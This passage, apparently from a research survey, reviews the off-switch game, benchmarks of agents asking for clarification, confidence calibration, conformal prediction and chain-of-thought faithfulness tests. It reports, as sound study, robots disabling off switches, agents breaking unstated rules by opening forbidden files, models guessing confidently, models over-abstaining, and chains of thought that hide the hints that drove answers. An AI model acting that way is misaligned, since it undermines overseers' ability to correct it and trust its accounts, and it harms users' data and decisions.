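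*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in how certain a robot should be about what a person wants. If it is too certain, and knows she is irrational, it has less incentive to let her switch it off. If it is too uncertain, it will defer to her but be too inefficient to be much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the person first communicates her preferences and the robot uses them to estimate what she wants. The robot never disables its off switch if she is fully rational. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

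Both results concern the robot's own uncertainty, which may be badly wrong. If travellers want such reservations cancelled 60% of the time, but the agent believes the figure is 95%, it will cancel without asking and the travellers will lose 2 on average. The theory also assumes that the robot's gains and losses are the same as the person's, which training doesn't guarantee. So the game explains why a well-informed, well-meaning agent would ask, but experiments are needed to show whether real agents do.

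### Missing goals and missing rules

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested recent agents on 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio, setting directory permissions and summarising access logs. They wrote each task in seven versions. One gave full instructions, and the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. They ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four agent programs, or scaffolds, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

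The group recorded whether the agent completed the intended task and whether it followed the intended constraints, including any no longer in the instructions. A run counted as a success only if the agent did both.

| What was unclear | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked for clarification | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
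| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

On average, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, though most of these runs broke no rules. Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points and led to the most processing, plausibly because agents were finding and comparing possible data sources. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule, which a user who checked only the finished work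 would not notice.

The test's design explains part of this collapse. In one task, the agent must find three meeting slots across time zones and draft an invitation. The full instructions forbid it to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that this material is private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is acting on that instruction. The 4.7% is therefore closer to a worst case, in which a user forgets to mention a limit and everything else steers the agent toward breaking it. It doesn't measure how often agents break rules they should have guessed.

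When the agents had full instructions, they broke a rule in only 1.3% of runs. But agents sometimes ignore a clear instruction, as Replit's agent did.

### Why asking would repair few violations

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and program on the same task with full instructions. They left the other runs unchanged.

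For missing goals, this raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%. For missing constraints, success rises only from zero to 3.2%, because agents asked in only 4.9% of those runs. With full instructions, the same combinations of task, model and program succeeded 64.8% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives 3.2%. The answers would have helped, since the same method puts success at 76.5% if every run had asked and received a complete answer.

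Even 3.2% may be too high. The method ignores any violation that comes before the agent's question, such as opening a forbidden file and asking about it afterwards. It also assumes that one question recovers all the missing information, whatever the agent asked about.

A missing goal is hard to overlook, because the agent doesn't know what to produce. In one run with missing context, GPT-5.6 Sol asked which company's transactions it should look for and where it should write the output. A missing prohibition doesn't stop the agent from working. In terms of the off-switch game, the agent acts as if it were almost certain that the action is welcome, so even a question that takes little effort seems pointless. The group sensibly advises users to state first what the agent may access and change.

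### Noticing without asking

Even when the goal was missing, agents asked for clarification in fewer than a third of runs. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave language models ambiguous and unambiguous questions, asking them in one setting to answer and in another to judge whether the question was ambiguous. The models often identified ambiguity when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer, they overwhelmingly gave a direct answer to one reading. Failure to notice gaps therefore can't be the whole reason agents seldom ask.

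Adding retrieved documents made the questions easier to answer, but it also made the models even less likely to ask users what they meant. Retrieval can therefore replace asking, even though a document that answers one reading of a question is not evidence that the user meant that reading.

Research agents have a similar problem on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues removed scope, technical terms and preferences from questions in three benchmarks. They gave the altered questions to two specialised research agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and to GPT-5.4 with search tools, and scored the answers against the original questions. When they removed all three kinds of detail, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

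For the two agents whose citations could be checked, how often the cited sources supported the claims did not change significantly. One question asked about nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked the references could find them all sound even if the answer addressed a different question from the one they meant to ask.

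With every kind of detail removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, and the specialised agents in 2% or fewer. In most cases the agents gave no sign of having noticed a gap. (The group judged this from what the agents wrote, so some of them might have recognised the ambiguity if someone had asked about it, like Su and Cardie's models.)

Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and carried on, which at least lets a reader spot a misunderstanding. But in three of the four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that didn't notice a gap. The group suggests that the gaps agents miss may be mainly mild ones, where a plausible guess is usually good enough.

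How often a model asks questions depends partly on the program it runs in. In AM-Bench, agents running in the program NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three programs. The larger of the two DeepSeek models asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with another program, OpenClaw. The settings may also have discouraged questions. For example, the researchers ran Codex, OpenAI's agent program, in a non-interactive mode.

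### What answers are worth

Pu and colleagues directly measured the effect of answers. They gave agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions and answered only questions about the missing details. They counted a task as solved if an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents must choose and combine software tools, the five models succeeded 39% to 47% of the time without asking questions. The tool for asking questions added 21 to 32 points, with Claude Opus 4.5 rising from 47% to 78%. The gains varied widely on other benchmarks. On code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing. On TheAgentCompany's office tasks, the gains were about 4 to 7 points.

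These figures don't show how much harm ordinary omissions do. The group chose MCP-Atlas tasks that its reference models could solve with full instructions, and selected the shortened versions so that agents had always failed on half of them. The simulated user also never forgets what it wanted, so $e$ in the off-switch example would be close to zero. But some of the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study could not have supplied the right technical term when they first asked, so a question from the agent might not have helped them much.

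On MCP-Atlas, asking recovered 29 to 45 points when a constraint was missing, whereas Huang and colleagues estimated a gain of about 3 on AM-Bench. But Pu and colleagues use "constraint" mostly for details of the task itself, such as a budget, or whether the "top" customers are those who spend most or those who order most often. Missing details like these affect the result the user asked for, and an agent can often see that it needs them. The constraints in AM-Bench mostly concern permission, and the finished work looks the same whether or not the agent had permission. Pu and colleagues also gave their agents a tool made for asking, so the different kinds of constraint may not explain the whole difference between the results.

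Vague information can be worse than missing information. Pu and colleagues noticed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident, wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to recognise. AM-Bench's request rates fit this pattern for goals, with agents asking more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. A user who adds a vague detail to be helpful may therefore make the agent less likely to ask the question she needs it to ask.

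### When the answer comes too late

An agent that builds a report around calendar quarters may discover thirty steps later that its user meant fiscal quarters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2026) studied how the value of an answer changes as work proceeds. The researchers took 84 of the LHAW tasks, disabled the agent's tool for asking questions, and supplied the missing information in a message at a fixed point in the work.

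The group's model starts from the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If this share is $C(t)$ at time $t$, then

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t)),$$

where $V(t)$ is the value of an answer at that time. An answer worth 0.40 at the start could be worth at most 0.10 once three quarters of the actions rest on a wrong assumption. The formula treats those actions as impossible to undo. It predicts that answers about goals lose value quickly, since nearly everything depends on the goal, while answers about which data to use should keep their value for longer.

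The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input data, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
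| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, the prediction about goals looks right. An answer about the goal 10% of the way through the task raised success from 0.40 to 0.78, restoring almost all of the lost performance, but the benefit was gone by 70%. This result rests on only 18 combinations of task and model. The tasks also took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first action or two. This suggests that an agent on a short task should settle the goal before doing much.

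The results in the body of the paper contradict the abstract's further claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying a missing constraint at 90% still gave 0.68, against 0.56 without it, and late answers about goals helped even more. This may be because code is easier to rewrite than other kinds of action are to reverse. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about goals made almost no difference, while answers about input data at 90% and about context at 70% left agents below the baseline, though the context figures rest on only five combinations of task and model. Agents rarely succeeded on the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, even with full instructions, so it reveals little about timing.

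The group also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Every task lacked something, so asking in about half of them isn't obviously too much, although the group calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier.

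Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the rates varied between studies. Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on tasks from the same benchmark, also with a tool for asking, and found rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. Such a large difference between studies suggests that the choice of tasks, the wording of the prompt or the agent program affects asking as much as the model does.

### Too many questions

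A question from an agent interrupts the user, delays the work, and can reduce her confidence in the system if it seems unnecessary. Pu and colleagues tested whether a model would take these drawbacks into account. They added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions on MCP-Atlas and measured progress by the share of intermediate checks the agent passed.

Without a note, the model asked 186 questions over 300 attempts and gained 23.3 points. When the note described a supervisor waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. When the note described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure, the model asked 124 and gained 16.7. The 80 extra questions for the supervisor added only 2.3 points, while asking the executive 62 fewer reduced the gain by 6.6. The model was also somewhat selective, asking most often when the missing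 detail was critical and the user was waiting, and least often when the detail was unimportant and the user was busy.

Models that ask more questions don't necessarily ask better ones. With the tool, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points in task success on MCP-Atlas, but Claude gained more than twice as much per question. A language model that reviewed the questions found faulty wording in almost all of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question, and judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessarily in 38% of them. Across the models, the most common wording fault was combining several questions into one.

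Frequent questions could also make the answers worse, which none of these experiments with simulated users could detect. Someone who receives dozens of requests for permission may start approving them without reading them. In the off-switch example, if this raised her error rate from 0.1 to 0.4, the value of asking would fall from 4.6 to 0.4 before counting the interruptions. An agent that asks about trivial matters can therefore make people less careful when it asks about serious ones.

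### Training systems to ask

Nguyen's point about systems that must complete their test tasks alone also applies here. Suppose the developer of the travel agent rewards every completed cancellation with 10 points and never finds out which ones harmed the traveller. Cancelling without asking then always earns 10 points, while asking earns 6 on average because the traveller refuses four times in ten. Training on this reward would teach the agent to stop asking, even though its questions were protecting her.

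Researchers have tried several ways to correct this. Gulati and colleagues cite one group that trained models in simulated conversations to choose between asking and answering, and others that taught models when to ask through counterfactual examples or rewards for individual steps. They object that these methods teach a model how uncertain it should be before it asks, but treat an answer as equally useful whenever it arrives. Wen and colleagues think researchers have not explored enough whether such methods carry over to long agent tasks. To train agents by imitation, developers would need records of long research projects that include well-judged questions, and such records are hard to obtain.

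Benchmarks like LHAW could help, because their designers know what each instruction lacks and whether agents can manage without it. A developer could reward questions about critical gaps and penalise questions about benign ones. Pu and colleagues plan to train models on such tasks. For permissions, the reward would also have to count violations of rules the user never mentioned, because an ordinary score for finished work leaves them out.

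The simulated user would also need some human failings. If answers take no time or effort and are always correct, asking is never worse than acting, even when the agent is 95% sure. An agent trained with such a user would have no reason to stop asking and would learn nothing about when a real person is likely to be busy or mistaken.

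## Can a system tell people when it is likely to be wrong?

An agent that is 95% sure the traveller has forgotten her reservation may do better to cancel it than to ask her, but only if the 95% is accurate. Developers can get a confidence figure from a model in several ways, which measure different things and fail in different circumstances.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers can treat low probabilities as a sign of doubt, but the probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. If a model puts all its probability on the answer Paris but splits it equally between "Paris" and "It's Paris", each version gets only half. To get around this, researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true", which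 they call P(True). Outsiders can't use either method if a company withholds the probabilities.

Later training can also distort a model's probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when it had only learned to predict text, and less so after reinforcement learning. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar effect in four families of small open models. When developers moved from training on example answers to training on preferences between answers, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about 9 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Rescaling the probabilities removed most of the difference, so this kind of distortion is fairly easy to repair.

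Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Disagreement is a good reason for doubt, but each extra answer requires running the model again. Agreement is also weak evidence that the answer is right if the model makes the same mistake every time.

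People can ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage. But the model generates that percentage like any other text, and ordinary training does little to make it match how often the model is right. The small models in Moon's study reported confidence close to 100% for most of their answers.

Verbal hedges such as "I would guess" fit more naturally into conversation, but they are vague and hard to score. Moon counted refusals to answer in two ways. For one reasoning model, the refusal rate was 20% when a language model judged the whole reply and 1% when a rule looked for phrases like "I don't know" in the first sentence.

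Abstention, or declining to answer, reduces confidence to a yes-or-no decision. The user doesn't have to interpret a number, but she can't see how low the model's confidence must be before it declines.

### Why training can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace confident falsehoods to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. It can learn spelling from regular patterns, but no pattern connects a person to a birthday. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that reproduces the statistics of that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A finished product could still avoid such errors. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise output "I don't know" would never state a falsehood.

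Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess never scores less than "I don't know", which earns nothing, and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. The group examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so they can end up favouring models that guess. A similar problem arises with Nguyen's agents, which must finish their test tasks alone.

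The group's remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is $q$, answering is worth

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only when $q$ exceeds $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering pay above 67%.)

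*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Some school examinations have also long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want benchmark designers to tell the model the penalty for errors, in the mainstream benchmarks rather than in separate tests of hallucination. Without a stated penalty, no imperfect model can be best for every user, because the more errors matter to a user, the less the model should guess. If the penalty is stated, the same model can guess freely at $t = 0$ and hold back at $t = 0.9$.

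### Frontier models under a stated penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the group tested the idea on four frontier models from late 2025. Each model answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first without any stated penalty. The researchers then added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers conflict. The percentages below are calculated from the group's published scores, to within about a point.

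| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard cut Gemini's errors by about two thirds, so comparing only two answers reveals a lot about whether a model is likely to be wrong. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Accuracy is also misleading for comparing models. Claude had the lowest accuracy, but when it answered, it was right slightly more often than GPT-5 or Grok 4.

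The researchers then stated the scoring rule with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At 75% and 90%, every model without the safeguard had a negative score, so it would have done better by never answering. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the comparison between companies is loose, but all four models were overconfident.

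### Declining more often without following the threshold

Moon asked whether models that decline more often are actually applying the threshold. The main experiment tested 12 versions of open models on 500 short questions. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the frontier models. Moon gave them the rule by itself, and then with an extra line containing the instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions the models declined.

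| Instruction | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Naming the option to abstain greatly changed how often the models declined to answer, but changing the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line naming that option, a stricter threshold led the models to decline slightly less. Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed belief about the answer, such as declining a question at a 50% threshold and answering it at 90%. In one version, this happened on 40% of the questions.

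A model might fail to apply a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed the models their own answers, stated the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to submit it. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better with a supplied probability (0.46 and 0.31), but their decisions about their own answers still barely changed with the threshold.

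Larger models respond more to a stated confidence threshold, though imprecisely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to abstain on multiple-choice questions when their confidence fell below a given level. According to Moon, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess among the four options would have been right 25% of the time. With the same instruction, Gemma 3 27B declined under 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases of the instruction, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%. A company that sets a threshold in its instructions therefore can't assume that the model will treat the number as a probability.

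Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Users rarely state a threshold, so a system that behaves well when given one may not do so in ordinary conversations. Their scoring also treats every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, so it has no category for a hedged answer that is partly useful.

### Training models to hold back

If instructions aren't enough, developers can build the penalty into training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with randomly chosen thresholds, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, attribute much of this failure to a detail of the training algorithm.

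The algorithm has the model attempt each question several times. It then subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose half the attempts are right and half are wrong. With a threshold of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the algorithm leaves them unchanged. With a threshold of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9, their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so the algorithm again produces 1 and −1. This removes the ninefold penalty before the model can learn from it. The same thing happens whenever the attempts earn only two different rewards, and He and colleagues found that few groups of attempts contained all three rewards.

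They stop dividing by the standard deviation. Penalties at high thresholds then become so large that they can destabilise training, so they gradually scale down the rewards at those thresholds, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than declining. Averaged over eight benchmarks, as the stated accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responds to the target, but when a user asks for 90% accuracy, about 19% of its answers are wrong, almost twice the error rate she agreed to.

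Training with penalties can also make a model decline too many questions. *KARL* (2026) describes models that begin to decline too often early in training and never recover. A weak model loses points on most of its answers, so declining tends to score better, and a model that declines everything produces no right answers to learn from. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, present their theory of this collapse as a caveat to Kalai's proposal. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a right answer. Under that reward alone, no model could score higher than one that declines everything. The trained model, Qwen3-8B, still answered many questions, declining 55.2% of one set and 27.5% of another, presumably because the method also discourages large changes from the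 model's earlier behaviour.

Wu and colleagues instead trained the model's stated confidence and let the user apply a threshold afterwards. Their reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. The average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

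This approach also suits users better, because they can see the system's confidence and choose their own thresholds. But the stated confidence has to vary with the question. When Moon trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to state calibrated percentages by imitating examples, two of them stated 29% for about 99% of the answers. The training had reduced overconfidence, but users couldn't tell from these percentages which answers to check.

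### Confidence during long tasks

A research agent may take dozens of steps before it answers. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the agent's confidence along the way predicts the outcome. The researchers ran each of five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, eight times on each of 646 hard research questions from three benchmarks. The agents could search the web and read pages, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers measured discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

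At the end of a task, stated confidence averaged about 0.85, while measures based on token probabilities averaged 0.66 to 0.70. For two of the models, the group also measured how much the final answers agreed across the eight runs. The best of these agreement measures averaged 0.82, against 0.84 for stated confidence on the same tasks, and required eight times the computing. Asking models for their confidence therefore gave the best results for the computing used, although agreement did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The finding may not extend beyond research questions, since Rabanser and colleagues found most models' stated confidence uninformative on airline requests.

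The measures gave warning only late in a run. Halfway through, none averaged above 0.60, and after 90% of the steps all were still below 0.70. Combining them didn't help. Li and colleagues attribute the late warning to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% once it found the right man. The early figures were for searches it went on to abandon.

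On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last change, but the correlation grew steadily over the next five steps. This fits the explanation that the changes caused the poor predictions, but doesn't prove it.

The group recommends letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than interrupting it. This suits research, where a failed search wastes only time and money, but not actions that take effect at once. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that the closest earlier work on training confidence focuses on single answers, not on whether an agent will eventually succeed at a long task.

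### Errors that raise no doubt

Better scoring can teach a model to act on its uncertainty, but it doesn't help with unknown unknowns, the errors a model makes with high confidence. Weld's dog classifier labels a white dog "not a dog" because of what it learned in training, and its confidence comes from the same training. The usual methods all miss the error because the classifier gives "not a dog" a high probability, repeated runs give the same answer, and a stated percentage would probably be high too. Penalizing errors doesn't make the classifier abstain either, since its estimated chance of being right is above any reasonable threshold. Catching the error requires information from outside the classifier.

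One option is a separate check that compares each new picture with the training data and raises an alarm if it finds nothing similar. Such checks often compare the classifier's internal summaries of pictures rather than the pictures themselves. An unfamiliar white dog is therefore more likely to trigger the alarm if the classifier relies on colour than if it has learned to ignore it. A classifier can also be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective had seen many asthmatic patients, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged them.

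Developers can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors, as Weld suggested. This requires cases where someone has looked up the right answer. Moon tried a very simple version that used labelled questions to convert P(True) into a realistic probability of being right, and applied the threshold outside the model.

| Threshold | Share of questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
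|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

These figures are averages over the 12 model versions. Unlike the models' own decisions, the external rule became stricter as the threshold rose. For OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, the rule did worse than never answering when Moon used 100 labelled questions, but better with 200 or more.

Predicting a model's errors may not require much information about that model. Moon used OLMo 3's own results to train it to decline questions it was likely to get wrong, but it chose which questions to decline no better than a copy trained on a different model's results. It had apparently learned which questions are hard in general, which is useful but won't reveal a weakness peculiar to one system. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, training on its own results gave a small advantage.

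### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, even if the system's own probabilities are inaccurate.

Suppose a developer wants a classifier to give a set of possible labels for each picture, with the correct label in the set at least 90% of the time. She has 99 labelled pictures that weren't used in training. For each one, she computes a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high score means the classifier did badly. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.85. For every new picture, she then keeps each label with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives 0.60 to "dog", 0.30 to "wolf" and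 0.10 to "fox", the set contains "dog" and "wolf". A large set shows the user that the classifier can't narrow down the answer.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest score. In general, for an error rate $\alpha$ that the developer chooses,

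$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The argument requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The argument holds for any classifier, however inaccurate, although a bad one will produce large prediction sets.

Like calibration, the 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. If white dogs are rare, the sets could leave out the right answer for every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Worse, the set for a white dog might contain only "not a dog", which looks like certainty. If white dogs appear only after the developer has collected her calibration pictures, the new cases no longer resemble the old ones and the guarantee doesn't apply.

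Like conformal prediction, Moon's recalibration needs new questions to resemble the labelled ones. When Moon calibrated the external rule on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, the rule answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and did worse than never answering. When Moon swapped the datasets, the rule was merely cautious. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of mismatch she will face. The problem is harder for agents because their actions affect what they encounter next.

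People therefore still need to spot-check unflagged answers, as the accountant did, using cases from where the system is used. Random checks will rarely catch errors confined to a very small group of cases, so someone who suspects such a group will do better to look for it directly.

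## Are a system's accounts of its reasoning and actions true?

The accountant could spot-check her system's warnings because she could look up the correct answers to her tax questions. She can't look up whether the reasons a system gives for an answer are the real ones. Researchers have therefore set up situations in which they introduce part of the cause of an answer themselves, so that they know that part in advance.

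### Three kinds of account

Suppose the traveller's agent books a flight with a long layover. While the agent works, its language model writes a chain of thought, which is text that leads towards a decision. When the agent finishes, it reports that it has booked and paid for the flight. If the traveller later asks why it chose that flight, it generates an explanation.

She can check the report of the booking with the airline. But the chain of thought and the later explanation describe what caused the choice, and no outside record of that exists. The later explanation is especially doubtful, because the model can produce plausible reasons for the choice whether or not they influenced it.

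An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, the caption generator that came with the bird classifier might mention a toucan's huge bill because people usually do when describing toucans, even if the classifier relied on the leaves in the background. A user would find the caption convincing and get no warning that the classifier may mislabel a different bird among the same leaves.

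In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) divide explanation methods into two groups. The first uses models simple enough to serve as their own explanation, like the readable rules that treated asthma as protective. The second, called post hoc methods, explains a finished model from outside. Two common post hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate which inputs mattered by examining how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Zhu and colleagues argue that post hoc methods suit agents poorly, because researchers developed them for single predictions, while an agent's early mistakes carry over into later decisions. An agent's chain of thought does cover the whole task, so it matters a good deal whether people can believe it.

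### The hint test

In the standard test of a chain of thought, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. If the model switches on 30 questions and its chain of thought mentions the hint on 12 of them, its faithfulness rate is 40%.

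*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to prompts for hard reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others placed the right answers in a regular position. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

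### Results on newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several from late 2025 or early 2026. The models answered 300 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. With six kinds of hint, this took 41,832 runs. One kind only reordered the options and changed few answers. The other five changed 10,276 answers. Young used two methods to check whether the models acknowledged the hints. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged each chain of thought. The second was a keyword search, and a panel of three models judged the cases in which the search found nothing.

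| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
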